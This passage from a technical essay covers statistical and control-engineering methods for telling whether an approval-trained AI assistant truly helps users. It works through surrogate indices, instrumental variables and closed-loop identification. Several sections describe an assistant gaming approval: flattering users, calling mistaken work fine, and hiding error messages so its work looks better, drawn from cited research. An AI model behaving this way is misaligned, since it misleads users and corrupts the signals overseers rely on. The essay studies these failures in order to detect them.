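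The estimate of 2 hours applies only to people who use the assistant when it is free and not otherwise, so it excludes enthusiasts who would pay for it. The calculation assumes that nobody uses the assistant less because they have free access, and that the subscription affects reports only through use of the assistant. The second assumption, which economists call the exclusion restriction, would fail if, for example, the subscription came with a training day on writing reports.

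### The Alibaba experiment

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, used this method on customer service at Taobao, a shopping site owned by Alibaba. The experiment ran for four weeks in early 2024 and covered 5,940 service workers with less than a year in the job. Alibaba gave a random 2,895 of them an assistant that read the customer's chat and suggested a diagnosis of the problem and a next step. Only the workers saw the suggestions, which they could send, edit or ignore. Customers could rate the service from 1 to 5 afterwards, and did so in about 15 per cent of 2.56 million chats.

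Alibaba also recorded whether the customer came back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38 per cent of chats. This measure is closer to H than a rating is, because it depends on whether the problem went away.

The researchers compared each worker's change from the previous four weeks with the change among workers without access. They then used access as an instrument for the share of chats in which a worker sent or edited a suggestion. The table's last column checks the exclusion restriction, explained below. Standard errors are in brackets.

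| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use in every chat | Effect of access on workers who never used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −8.2% (1.2) | −32.3% (4.6) | +1.0% (1.9) |
| Length of chat | −1.1% (0.5) | −4.2% (2.0) | −0.8% (0.8) |
| Customer rating, 1 to 5 | +0.042 (0.018) | +0.184 (0.079) | +0.039 (0.030) |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2, in points | −1.2 (0.5) | −5.4 (2.1) | −1.1 (0.8) |
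| Customers returning with the same problem, in points | 0.0 (0.2) | 0.0 (0.9) | 0.0 (0.3) |

The second column is the first divided by the effect of access on use. For ratings, access raised the share of chats with AI suggestions by 22.8 percentage points, and 0.042 / 0.228 = 0.184. (The percentages are differences in logarithms, which overstate large changes. The 32.3 per cent is really a fall of about 28 per cent.)

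Access to the assistant raised ratings, but customers came back with the same problem as often as before. The estimate rules out a change in that rate of more than about half a percentage point. A company that looked only at ratings would have concluded that the assistant improved the service, without learning that it solved no more problems.

Ni and colleagues don't regard the higher ratings as an error. Customers got a diagnosis sooner, typed less and uploaded fewer pictures. These benefits are small but real, and the researchers argue that a measure of solved problems would miss them. They also point out that Alibaba's rules on refunds and exchanges stayed the same, so workers had no new solutions to offer. Whether approval misled the company depends on whether H is meant to include an easier conversation. The count of returning customers is also imperfect, since it counts customers who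 gave up as having had their problems solved.

Among the fifth of workers with the best ratings before the experiment, ratings and results both worsened with access to the assistant. Their average rating fell by 0.28 points, and the share of their customers who came back rose by 0.9 percentage points. Among the fifth with the worst ratings, the average rating rose by 0.81 points, but the share of customers who came back did not change. Some of this contrast may be chance, because workers who had an unlucky month tend to get better ratings in the next one. The 0.81-point rise is almost the same as the group's raw rise of 0.80, which would include any such recovery.

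The exclusion restriction requires that access affected customers only when workers used a suggestion. It would fail if workers read a suggestion, learned something from it and wrote their own reply, since Alibaba would record that chat as one without AI. Ni and colleagues tested this by looking at workers who had access but never used a suggestion. If access works only through use, it should have no effect on these workers. They found no statistically significant effect on any outcome and took this as support for the assumption.

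The check is convincing for the time taken to identify a problem, where the effect on workers who never used the assistant was close to zero and clearly different from −8.2 per cent. It is much weaker for ratings, because the estimate for these workers, 0.039, is nearly as large as the 0.042 for everyone, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.02 to +0.10. The data are therefore consistent with no direct effect and with a direct effect that accounts for the whole rise. If access raised everyone's ratings directly by 0.039, the effect of use would be (0.042 − 0.039) / 0.228, or about 0.01 points instead of 0.18. The first column doesn't have this problem, because it measures the total effect of access, whether or not that effect comes through use.

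Randomly assigning access works just as well for an assistant trained on approval, as long as the company measures results. But the estimated effect of use can mislead when the company compares versions. Suppose people use the old version for 40 per cent of their tasks and save an average of 4 minutes per task, counting the tasks they do without it. That is 10 minutes per use. Training on approval makes the assistant more pleasant, so people use the new version for 80 per cent of their tasks, but they still save an average of 4 minutes per task. The effect per use falls from 10 minutes to 5, although users save the same amount of time overall. The effect of access, which is 4 minutes per task for both versions, gives the right comparison.

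The larger difficulty is that experiments take too long. Alibaba's took four weeks, and a company on Cursor's five-hour cycle could release more than 130 versions in that time, so the result would describe an assistant that nobody still used. People may also refuse to give up an assistant they like, as METR found, and a company can't easily stop them from using a competitor's.

### Student ratings of professors

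Random assignment can also test an approval signal directly, by checking whether the people or versions with the best ratings produce the best results. The clearest example is *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010), which studied the United States Air Force Academy, where the registrar randomly assigns students to professors for compulsory courses. Everyone in a course has the same syllabus and sits the same exam, and in mathematics the professors share the marking, so a lenient marker can't give his own class an advantage.

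Students who take introductory calculus must also take later courses that build on it, such as engineering, whether or not their first professor was any good. The researchers could therefore measure what each calculus professor contributed both to the calculus exam and to performance in the later courses. They used a model of the form

score = student's background + semester + λ + class effect + error

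where λ is the professor's value added, or how much better that professor's students do than similar students of other professors. Each professor has one λ for the calculus course and another for the later courses. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised scores by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation in either case.

Carrell and West then ranked the calculus professors by both kinds of value added and by students' answers to a question about how effectively the professor had helped them learn:

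| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Student ratings and value added in calculus | +0.36 |
| Student ratings and value added in later courses | −0.31 |
| Value added in calculus and in later courses | −0.68 |

Students gave better ratings to professors who helped them do well on the coming exam, but those professors tended to prepare them worse for later courses. The professor who prepared students worst for later courses had the sixth-best ratings. Carrell and West can only speculate about why. Professors saw the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may have taught closely to it, while others may have covered more ground and given students a deeper understanding.

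The correlations probably exaggerate the conflict. They use estimates that the researchers had adjusted for noise, and the model's own figures imply a correlation of only about −0.15 between the two kinds of value added, which is not statistically significant. In an earlier version of the study, which covered more subjects, Carrell and West reached a milder conclusion, calling student ratings "poor predictors" of later achievement rather than negative ones.

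Even the milder conclusion would matter to a company that makes a tutoring assistant. It could copy the design by randomly assigning students to versions for a term, collecting their ratings, and later testing all the students without the assistant. With two or three versions, it couldn't estimate a correlation, but it would learn which version taught students most and whether students had rated that version highest. The result would apply only to those versions. If the academy had started to promote professors for their ratings, the professors might have changed how they taught, and the old correlations would then no longer have applied.

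### The surrogate index

Carrell and West had to wait for students to finish their later courses. A company that can't wait may instead use a surrogate, an early outcome that stands in for a later one. For example, doctors use tumour size to judge a cancer drug before they know how long patients live.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early outcomes into a single prediction of the later one. Their method needs two sets of data. In the experiment, the company knows which version each user had (W, which is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old), the user's early outcomes (S) and their earlier characteristics (X), but doesn't yet know the later result (Y). In past data it knows S, X and Y, but nobody has to have been in an experiment. The surrogate index is the average later result in the past data for people with given early outcomes and characteristics:

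μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x] in the past data

The company works out this value for everyone in the experiment and compares the groups:

estimated effect = E[μ(S, X) | W = 1] − E[μ(S, X) | W = 0]

Y₀ cancels out when a company compares two versions, so the effect on Y equals the difference in H between them. When the relationships are linear, the method multiplies the new version's effect on each early outcome by that outcome's coefficient in a regression fitted to the past data, then adds the products.

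The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: chance decides who gets which version, at least among people with the same X.
- Surrogacy: among people with the same S and X, the version makes no further difference to Y.
- Comparability: people with the same S and X have the same distribution of Y in the past data as in the experiment.

Random assignment ensures unconfoundedness. Surrogacy is the most demanding assumption because it requires the new version to affect the later result only through the early outcomes the company has recorded. Athey and colleagues prove that a company can't detect a violation of these assumptions from the two datasets, however large the datasets are. It can test the assumptions only if it also observes later results in an experiment.

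The researchers had such an experiment, on a job-training programme in California that had followed people at four sites for nine years. They pretended not to know the long-run results at one site, Riverside, and predicted them from employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first six quarters, using data from the other three sites. The predictions came close to the real long-run effects. For average employment, the standard error was 35 per cent smaller than with the actual outcomes, because the index leaves out variation in people's later lives unrelated to the programme.

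An organisation can also use such an index to choose its actions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to decide which customers a business should target, then checked the results against revenue after 18 months. From the second month on, the index's estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. A policy optimised directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the business's existing policy. This is encouraging, but the study chose who should receive a fixed treatment, whereas training an assistant changes the treatment itself.

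### The surrogate paradox

Now suppose that a company uses approval as its only surrogate. In its past data, each extra unit of approval goes with 0.5 units of help. A new version, which the company has trained on approval, raises approval by 0.2. The index gives

0.5 × 0.2 = +0.10

But the new version wins some of its approval by telling users that mistaken work is fine, and this directly lowers help by 0.15. The true effect is

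0.5 × 0.2 − 0.15 = −0.05

The company would release the new version believing that it helps users more, when it helps them less. The index has the wrong sign whenever the direct loss exceeds 0.10. Testing the version on more users would make the estimate of 0.2 more precise but would not reduce the error.

The surrogate paradox is statisticians' name for a case where a change improves a surrogate that is generally associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) note in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that this can happen even when the surrogate and outcome are highly correlated. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a form of the paradox in online products, where a change can raise short-term engagement but lower long-term retention.

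The paper on online products explains that surrogacy also fails when something unrecorded influences both the early and the late outcome, even if the treatment has no direct effect on the late outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) addresses the same problem. For example, experienced users might press thumbs-up more often and also get better results because they know what to ask. The 0.5 in the company's past data would then partly reflect experience, and raising approval by 0.2 would raise the late outcome by less than 0.10 even without any flattery.

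Training on approval makes a direct effect more likely because it rewards any change that raises approval, even one that doesn't improve the user's result or makes it worse. Such training can also violate comparability, because the same approval may no longer mean the same thing, as in the four-reply example after heavy training.

Using the random assignment of versions as an instrument for approval would not avoid these problems, because the version also affects help by a route other than approval, which violates the exclusion restriction. In the example, dividing the effect on help by the effect on approval would give −0.05 / 0.2 = −0.25. This would wrongly imply that approval itself is harmful and that the company should make its assistant less popular. As Athey and colleagues explain, surrogacy includes the same assumption, that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate.

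Adding surrogates can help. Athey and colleagues imagine a company that predicts purchases from clicks on its advertisements. If the past advertisements were informative, clicks and purchases will be correlated. The index will then overrate a clickbait advertisement that gets many clicks from people with no interest in the product. Also recording how long people stay on the website would correct part of the error. In the approval example, suppose the company also checks a sample of replies for mistakes, and that in past data each extra unit of mistakes reduces help by 1 unit. If the new version raises mistakes by 0.15, an index with both measures gives 0.5 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.15 = −0.05, the correct value. But if the company then trained the assistant on this index, the assistant could learn to raise the score in ways that neither measure covers.

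*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) points out that most surrogate methods estimate the long-term effect of a short treatment, such as a training course. People may, however, use an assistant every day for years. Outcomes from the first two weeks can't reflect the effects of the next fifty weeks of use, during which a student's skills might decline or a user might learn to spot the assistant's errors.

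### Learning from past experiments

Large companies have often run hundreds of A/B tests. If they recorded long-run outcomes for enough of them, they can check whether changes that raised approval also tended to improve those outcomes. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) describes this approach. It compares each past test's effect on a proxy, such as approval, with its effect on the long-run outcome, and uses the relationship across tests to predict the long-run effect in a new test where only the proxy is available.

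This method avoids the confounding between users that can bias a surrogate index, because each effect comes from random assignment. It assumes that the new test is, in effect, another random draw from the same population of tests as the old ones. It doesn't require surrogacy, so treatments can also affect the outcome directly, as long as those direct effects follow the same pattern in the new test as in the old ones.

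The company can't simply correlate the estimated effects, though. Each estimate includes sampling noise, and the noise in the two metrics is related because they come from the same users. If one group happens to contain more people who are good at using the assistant, it will have both more thumbs-ups and better results, even if the versions are identical. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) gives the relationship for tests with n users in each group:

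covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + 2Ω / n

Ω describes how the metrics vary together among individual users. The company can estimate Ω from its user data and subtract the last term. It can then divide the remaining covariance by the variance of the true effects on approval to get the expected change in results per unit of approval.

The correction can reverse the conclusion, as in this invented example:

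| | Variance of effects on approval | Covariance of effects on approval and results | Change in results per unit of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated effects | 10 | +2 | +0.20 |
| Sampling noise | 6 | +3 | |
| True effects | 4 | −1 | −0.25 |

Without the correction, the company would think that versions with more approval tend to bring better results, when they tend to bring worse ones. Adding more tests of the same size wouldn't help, because each would contain the same kind of noise. Tests ten times larger would cut the noise to a tenth and give an uncorrected figure of −0.15, which at least has the right sign.

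*PROXIMA* (2026) calls a proxy reliable only if its effects correlate with long-term effects across tests, it leads to the same release decision as those effects would in most tests, and both hold in every group of users. The last condition matters because approval may be a better guide for some kinds of task than for others.

Training on approval undermines the assumption that the new test resembles the old ones. Suppose any change to an assistant can make it more useful by an amount q and more flattering by an amount f. Both raise approval, but flattery lowers help:

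effect on approval = q + f

effect on help = q − f

In past tests, engineers were mostly fixing errors and making the assistant faster. Across those tests, usefulness (q) has a variance of 0.9, flattery (f) has a variance of 0.1, and the two are unrelated. The company therefore estimates that each point of approval brings (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8 points of help, which is correct for the changes it tested. It then trains the assistant on approval, and approval rises by 10 points, 2 from usefulness and 8 from flattery. Under the earlier estimate, help should rise by 8 points, but it falls by 6.

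The error arises because nobody was trying to raise approval in the old tests, so flattery varied little. Once a company trains for approval, the gains come mainly from whatever raises it most easily, which may be flattery. Meta's correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual hearts has the same weakness, and neither measures help. A company could include data from past versions that it trained on approval, if it measured their long-run results. But it would need versions trained on approval about as heavily as the new one, since moderate and heavy training can have opposite effects, as in the four-reply example.

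### Calibrating cheap scores

A company that doubts whether an old relationship between a score and an outcome still holds can check it on a few of the new version's replies. Landesberg and Narayan include this check in their method, Causal Judge Evaluation, which combines an easily obtained score for every reply, such as a language-model judge's rating, with a trusted outcome for a small sample of replies.

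First, the company collects trusted outcomes Y for some replies from its existing version and fits a function f that turns a cheap score S into an expected outcome. The function can also use other information X, such as the length of the reply, since judges tend to favour long replies. Landesberg and Narayan use isotonic regression, which fits whatever curve matches the data best as long as it never falls when the score rises. Next, the company has each new version answer the same prompts and averages the converted scores:

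estimated value of version π = average of f(S, X) over its replies

This estimate is right on average only if f makes no overall error on the new version's replies, that is, if

E[Y − f(S, X)] = 0 under π

The company tests this condition by obtaining trusted outcomes for a small random sample of the new version's replies. If the average error is clearly different from zero, the company must refit f or not report a value for that version. This method replaces the surrogacy assumption, which the company couldn't check in its data, with one it can check by paying for more trusted outcomes.

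Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five versions of an assistant, including a near copy of the original, one that used a stronger model, and one instructed to be unhelpful. GPT-5 supplied the trusted outcomes, at 16 times the price of the cheap judge. With trusted outcomes for 5 per cent of prompts, the method ranked pairs of versions correctly 99 per cent of the time; the average across all the settings they tried was 94 per cent. Confidence intervals based on the raw scores contained the true value in none of 50 repeats, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95 per cent of the time.

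The test for average error also worked. The near copy, the stronger model and the version with different instructions passed, while the unhelpful version failed because its replies were on average 0.31 worse than their converted scores indicated.

Landesberg and Narayan report that the method cost a fourteenth as much as getting trusted outcomes for everything. That matches the cost of scoring all five versions cheaply and checking 5 per cent of one version's replies. A company that had trained the versions on approval would need to check 5 per cent of every version's replies, which would raise the cost to about a ninth of the full amount.

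The researchers also tried reusing logged replies from the original version instead of collecting new ones, giving more weight to those the new version would be more likely to write. The weight is π(y) / π₀(y), the reply's probability under the new version divided by its probability under the original. This method ranked pairs of versions correctly only 38 per cent of the time, and 47 per cent after the researchers made the weights less extreme, which is no better than guessing. For versions that differed meaningfully from the original, only 19 to 49 per cent of the logged replies were typical of what the new version would write. Training on approval creates the same problem when it moves an assistant far from its old replies.

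The benchmark shows that a cheap judge can stand in for an expensive one, GPT-5. But GPT-5's rating doesn't measure how a reply worked out for the user, and it might share some of the cheap judge's biases. To estimate H, a company would need trusted outcomes such as accepted tax returns or exam results, which take longer to arrive and cost far more than 16 times as much as a judge's score.

The four-reply example shows what the check can detect. Suppose the company knows each reply's approval and fits the curve to the original policy. Because the curve can't fall as approval rises, it can't represent the most popular reply being wrong. The best fit gives each of the three replies with an approval of 0.5 or more a 93 per cent chance of being correct, and gives the blunt wrong reply no chance.

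| Training pressure | Correct replies, predicted from approval | Correct replies, actual |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 65% | 65% |
| k = 3 | 86% | 78% |
| k = 7 | 92% | 65% |
| k = 10 | 93% | 48% |

At k = 7 and k = 10, checking 50 replies would almost certainly reveal the error. At k = 3, the 95 per cent interval from 50 replies would extend about 10 points on each side, so the company would usually miss an error of 8 points. It would need to check about 160 replies to have an 80 per cent chance of finding it. A pass therefore means only that any error is probably too small to detect with that sample. Errors can also cancel out between kinds of task and go unnoticed unless the company checks each kind separately.

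Companies can also test changes on simulated users. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), of Spotify, treat a language model's response as a surrogate for a person's. They tested this on headline experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive. The effects on simulated readers were 39 per cent as large as those on real ones, but a flexible calibration to human data closed the gap. They recommend averaging several responses for each simulated person, because the randomness in a single response makes effects look smaller than they are. They also warn that nobody can verify the method's assumptions for a truly new change without data from people. A version of an assistant that flatters users in a way no earlier version did would be such a change.

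If the company has a random sample of trusted outcomes from the new version, it can use them to correct the estimate as well as to test it. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, analyse estimators that, for a simple average, take the form

average of f over all replies + average of (Y − f) over the checked replies

At k = 10, the first term would be about 93 per cent and the second about −44 points, which gives the true 48 per cent after rounding. This estimator doesn't require approval to mean what it used to mean, because the checked replies come from the new version. The company has to choose those replies at random, because relying on users who volunteered their results would bring back the selection problem with thumbs-up buttons.

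Ji and colleagues' version of the estimator also refits f and reduces its influence when it predicts badly, so in large samples the cheap scores never make the estimate less precise. The gain in precision depends on how closely the cheap scores correlate with trusted outcomes under the new version of the assistant. With a correlation of 0.7 and plentiful cheap scores, the company needs to check only about half as many replies as it would without them. With a correlation near zero, the cheap scores don't reduce the number of replies it needs to check. Training on approval can lower the correlation to that level, so a company may need to check the most replies for the versions it has trained most heavily on approval.

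## Control-theoretic methods for estimating usefulness inside the loop

The methods in the previous section mostly compare whole versions of an assistant. A company may also want to know how a single behaviour, such as reassurance, affects users while the assistant keeps adjusting it to each of them. Engineers face the same problem with thermostats. A thermostat turns up the heating when a room gets cold, so its records show the heating running hardest in the coldest hours, and an analyst who relied on that correlation alone could wrongly conclude that heating cools rooms.

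Closed-loop identification, a branch of control engineering, estimates how an input affects a system while a controller sets that input from the system's output. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, explain why engineers can't always switch the controller off first. Doing so may be unsafe or stop production, and in biological and economic systems the feedback may be part of the system itself. Similarly, researchers couldn't study ordinary conversations using an assistant that ignored what its user wrote.

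To apply the method to an assistant, let u be how much reassurance it gives, y the user's progress on the task, and v everything else that affects progress, such as the difficulty of the task. Each is measured from its average. Then

y = bu + v

u = −Ky + r

The company wants to know b, the effect of reassurance on progress. K is how strongly the assistant reacts to the user, and a positive K means it reassures people more when they are doing badly. Training on approval can raise K if struggling users like reassurance. The last term, r, is random variation that the company adds on purpose, which engineers call excitation.

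In the loop considered here, the assistant is the controller, and training changes how it reacts. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the language model as the system being controlled and reinforcement learning as the controller.

### What an ordinary regression finds

Solving the two equations gives

u = (r − Kv) / (1 + bK)

y = (br + v) / (1 + bK)

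A hard task (a negative v) lowers progress and raises reassurance, so the two tend to move in opposite directions even if reassurance helps. If the company fits a straight line to y against u, the slope is their covariance divided by the variance of u:

slope = (b · var(r) − K · var(v)) / (var(r) + K² · var(v))

With b = 0.5, K = 2 and both variances equal to 1, the slope is −1.5 / 5 = −0.3, so the regression makes reassurance look harmful even though it helps.

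If the company adds no variation, var(r) is zero and the slope is −1/K, which does not depend on the effect b. The company would have measured how its own assistant reacts to users and mistaken this for how users react to the assistant. Gustavsson and colleagues give the same result for standard methods that ignore the order of events, and *Adaptive Control* (2024) shows that estimates approach −1/K when outside disturbances are large compared with the added signal. Recording more conversations would only make the estimate of −1/K more precise.

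### Using the added variation

The company chose r at random, so r is unrelated to the difficulty of the task and affects progress only through reassurance. That makes it an instrumental variable, like access in the Alibaba experiment:

cov(y, r) / cov(u, r) = b

In the example, one extra unit of r raises reassurance by 0.5 and progress by 0.25. The ratio, 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, is the correct answer. The table shows how both estimates depend on the amount of added variation. The last column gives the number of conversations needed for the instrumental-variable estimate to have a standard error of 0.02.

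| Variance of r | Slope of the ordinary regression | Estimate with r as the instrument | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | None | – |
| 0.01 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.50 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 2,500 |
| 76 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 130 |

The ordinary regression estimate is within 10% of the true value only when the random variation far outweighs the assistant's normal behaviour. The instrument works with variations so small that users might hardly notice them, but it then needs many more conversations.

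Engineers distinguish three approaches to the problem. The calculation above is a joint input-output approach, because it treats both reassurance and progress as responses to r. Enqvist also teaches a two-stage version in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, a lecture at Linköping University. This version first predicts the input from r, then relates the output to the predicted input. Economists call this two-stage least squares.

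The indirect approach measures only the effect of r on progress, 0.25, and works back to b using the known controller. The formula is

b = 0.25 / (1 − 0.25 · K)

With the correct K of 2, this gives 0.5. A company that believed K was 3 would get 1, twice the true effect. Engineers often know the controller because they built it, but K isn't written down anywhere in an assistant's weights, so the joint approach suits assistants better. The 0.25 is still useful because it is how much users would gain from an instruction to be more reassuring in the running product, where the assistant eases off again as they make progress.

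The direct approach ignores r and fits a model to u and y alone, including a model of how the outside influences change over time. Enqvist notes that it needs no knowledge of the controller and is the most precise of the three if the model is right. But it can fail in a way that the data don't reveal. Suppose progress carries over from one message to the next:

yₜ = ρ · yₜ₋₁ + b · uₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here ρ is the share of a lead or lag that persists without help, and e is unpredictable. If the assistant always gives reassurance of −K · y, the equation becomes

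yₜ = (ρ − bK) · yₜ₋₁ + eₜ

The data determine only ρ − bK. Suppose K = 1 and ρ − bK = 0.3, so users who fall behind make up 70 per cent of the gap by the next message. Perhaps reassurance helped, and 80 per cent of the gap would have persisted without it (ρ = 0.8, b = 0.5). Or perhaps the users would have recovered just as quickly alone (ρ = 0.3, b = 0). Both explanations fit every conversation equally well, and knowing K does not help to choose between them, as Gustavsson and colleagues point out about an equivalent example.

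A second controller does help. If another version reacts less strongly, with K = 0.4, and its users give a figure of 0.6, then

ρ − b = 0.3

ρ − 0.4 · b = 0.6

and so b = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8. For one input and one output, Gustavsson and colleagues prove that switching between two suitably different controllers is enough even without added variation. In general the number of controllers must be at least 1 plus the number of inputs divided by the number of outputs. To separate the effects of ten behaviours on one measure of progress, a company would need at least 11 versions, or it could use one version and vary each behaviour independently.

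Forssell and Ljung brought the approaches into a single framework in *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999), but each still depends on its assumptions. *From closed-loop identification to dynamic networks* shows that the direct method fails when sensors are noisy or when different parts of the system share a disturbance. A company that judges progress from the user's messages has a noisy sensor. The formulas above are also linear, which conversations probably aren't. For nonlinear systems, *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) finds that the indirect approach reduces the bias from feedback without eliminating it. And b has to stay constant during the experiment, but it will change if users learn to discount the reassurance, which is the problem described in the Lucas critique.

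### Variation of the right kind

The added signal must also vary in enough different ways. Suppose each extra unit of reassurance raises a user's progress on the current message by 0.5 but lowers it by 0.3 on the next one, because the user stops checking their work. If the assistant alternates between one unit above its usual level and one unit below, every reassuring message follows an unreassuring one. The estimated effect per unit is then 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, although a steady extra unit of reassurance would raise progress by only 0.2 per message.

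Engineers rule this out with a condition called persistent excitation. Put m successive values of the signal in a list:

φₜ = (rₜ, rₜ₋₁, …, rₜ₋ₘ₊₁)

The signal is persistently exciting of order m if the long-run average of φₜφₜᵀ is a positive definite matrix. This means that no weighted sum of the m values, with fixed weights that are not all zero, is always zero. The alternating signal satisfies this only for m = 1, since any two successive values add to zero. A coin flip before each message satisfies it for every m and would separate the gain of 0.5 from the later loss of 0.3.

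Randomizing the level of reassurance for each message still reveals little about slow effects. Over a year, every user would receive roughly the same total amount, so that amount would barely differ between users whose skills had declined and users whose skills had not. To measure an effect that takes months to appear, the company would have to keep each user at the same level for months.

Variation has a downside, because some users get more or less reassurance than the assistant would otherwise have chosen. In the example with K = 2, an r with a variance of 1 raises the variance of progress from 0.25 to 0.31. Gustavsson and colleagues offer a rule of thumb: use feedback to keep the output as steady as possible, then add random variation until the output varies as much as is acceptable. They also found that, in a simple system with a limit on the variance of the output, the most informative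 experiments kept a controller running. A company therefore need not make its assistant unresponsive to learn what reassurance does. But the rule limits only the variance, and a company should also care how badly any one user might fare.

### Acting well and learning

Around 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum used the name "dual control" for the problem of choosing actions that both produce good results now and provide information for later. The two aims often conflict. A controller that always takes the action currently estimated to be best may never collect the data that would show another action is better.

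Suppose a company thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that reassurance saves users 4 minutes per conversation and a 40 per cent chance that it wastes 4 minutes. Reassuring everyone saves an expected 0.8 minutes per conversation, or 80,000 minutes over 100,000 conversations. The company could instead reassure a random half of users in the first 1,000 conversations, then reassure everyone or no one depending on the result. If the test gives the right answer, the expected saving is 400 minutes during the test and 2.4 minutes in each later conversation, for a total of 238,000 minutes.

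The test isn't worth running if the result will soon be out of date. Over 1,200 conversations, reassuring everyone saves an expected 960 minutes, while testing first saves 880. A company that replaces its model several times a day would therefore do better to study behaviours that persist across versions.

Exact solutions to dual control problems are practical only for small systems, so engineers usually settle for a good controller with some deliberate variation. Training on approval tends to reduce variation, leaving the company with few unpopular replies to learn from.

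### Harms that approval can't reveal

In all these calculations, the company records the user's progress. If it records only approval (A), the same methods will correctly estimate the effect of reassurance on approval but not on help (H), even with random variation.

Control engineers call a system observable if someone who knows how it works can recover its internal state from its inputs and outputs. Suppose that reassurance improves a user's mood, s, but also adds to a hidden loss of skill, z, and that approval depends only on mood:

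sₜ₊₁ = 0.9 · sₜ + uₜ

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + g · uₜ

Aₜ = sₜ

The harm per unit of reassurance, g, does not appear in the equations for mood or approval. The company's records would be the same whether g were 0 or 100, so no amount of approval data could distinguish a harmless assistant from a very harmful one.

Most harms probably affect approval eventually. If users become unhappy as they lose skill, the first equation gains a term, −h · z, and approval falls. But the data then determine only the product of h and g, so a serious harm that users barely notice looks the same as a slight harm that annoys them. To tell these apart, the company needs a second sensor, such as a test of what users can do without the assistant.

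In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a related result for training on people's choices between two replies. They consider an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user, who sees only the log and rates it by what they believe happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a log without errors leads the user to think there is a 90 per cent chance that the installation worked and a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure. If success is worth 10 to the user and a hidden failure −10, the log is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. The log would also be worth 8 to someone who valued both outcomes at 8, so nobody can tell from ratings of the log whether the user minds hidden failures.

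Lang and colleagues prove that the data cannot rule out any change in values that cancels out in this way, even with unlimited comparisons and full knowledge of the user's beliefs. They call these changes the ambiguity. In some situations the ambiguity is only a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best, but in others it is large enough that the trained assistant can do arbitrarily badly.

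Ordinary training doesn't model the user's beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that an assistant trained this way, if it falls short of the best possible one, must make its work look better than it is, go to wasteful lengths to make a good impression, or both. Accounting for what the user could see improved results in their small experiments. But a company would first have to find out what its users believe, which is hard for millions of people.

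### Published work on recommenders and forecasts

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, separate the user's hidden state from the clicks and purchases that a platform records, and let recommendations affect both. They note that engineers don't traditionally design recommenders this way. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (2024) does design one as a feedback controller that accounts for how recommendations shift users' opinions. The controller needs to know those opinions, how sensitive they are to recommendations, and users' clicking habits. A platform knows none of these, so the design includes a running estimate of each.

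Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, ask whether an outsider who can't add random variation could use natural events instead. A rise in the price of Bitcoin, for example, leads more people to watch videos about cryptocurrency whatever the platform recommends. They prove that one such shock isn't enough in their general model, because the platform may always give users with the same viewing history the same recommendations. If shocks occur in two successive periods, the earlier one can change past recommendations, which still influence current ones, and the later one leads people with different pasts to watch the same things now. The outsider can then compare people who watch the same things but get different recommendations.

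The method requires the platform's current action to depend on its previous one, so it would fail for an assistant whose replies depended only on the user's present state. It also requires the recent past to capture everything relevant about the user. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner tested the approach on synthetic data and on avocado sales, with price as the platform's action. When they adjusted for one earlier period, they could make every comparison they needed. When they adjusted for nine, 26 per cent of the data had a history that never occurred with a high price. A conversation contains far more detail than nine periods of avocado sales, so exactly matching histories would be rarer.

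*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies forecasts that affect what they predict, such as a credit score that raises a borrower's interest rate and so makes default more likely. If the score is a fixed function of the borrower's details, the data generally can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of those details. Adding randomness to the score solves this problem, provided that the lender records the score each person received. An assistant's choice of words is already partly random, which gives a company some variation to work with. But a more reassuring reply may also be longer or less accurate, so the company can estimate the effect of the whole reply more easily than the effect of reassurance alone.

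These studies concern recommender systems, prices and forecasts. Their methods may not work as well for estimating an assistant's effect on its users' results as they do in a factory.

### Random variation in style or reward

In a small share of conversations, a company could give the assistant a randomly chosen instruction, such as to be slightly more or less reassuring. It would record the instruction, the reassurance in the reply and the user's later result. Estimating the effect of reassurance from these records assumes that the instruction changes nothing else that affects the user's result. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to sound warmer made them less accurate, so the company would have to check this assumption or treat the estimate as the effect of the whole instruction.

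The company could also vary the weight that training gives to approval, as Meta did with hearts, though measuring users' results under each weight would be new. This tests the decision the company actually faces, but each weight changes many behaviours at once and requires a separately trained model.

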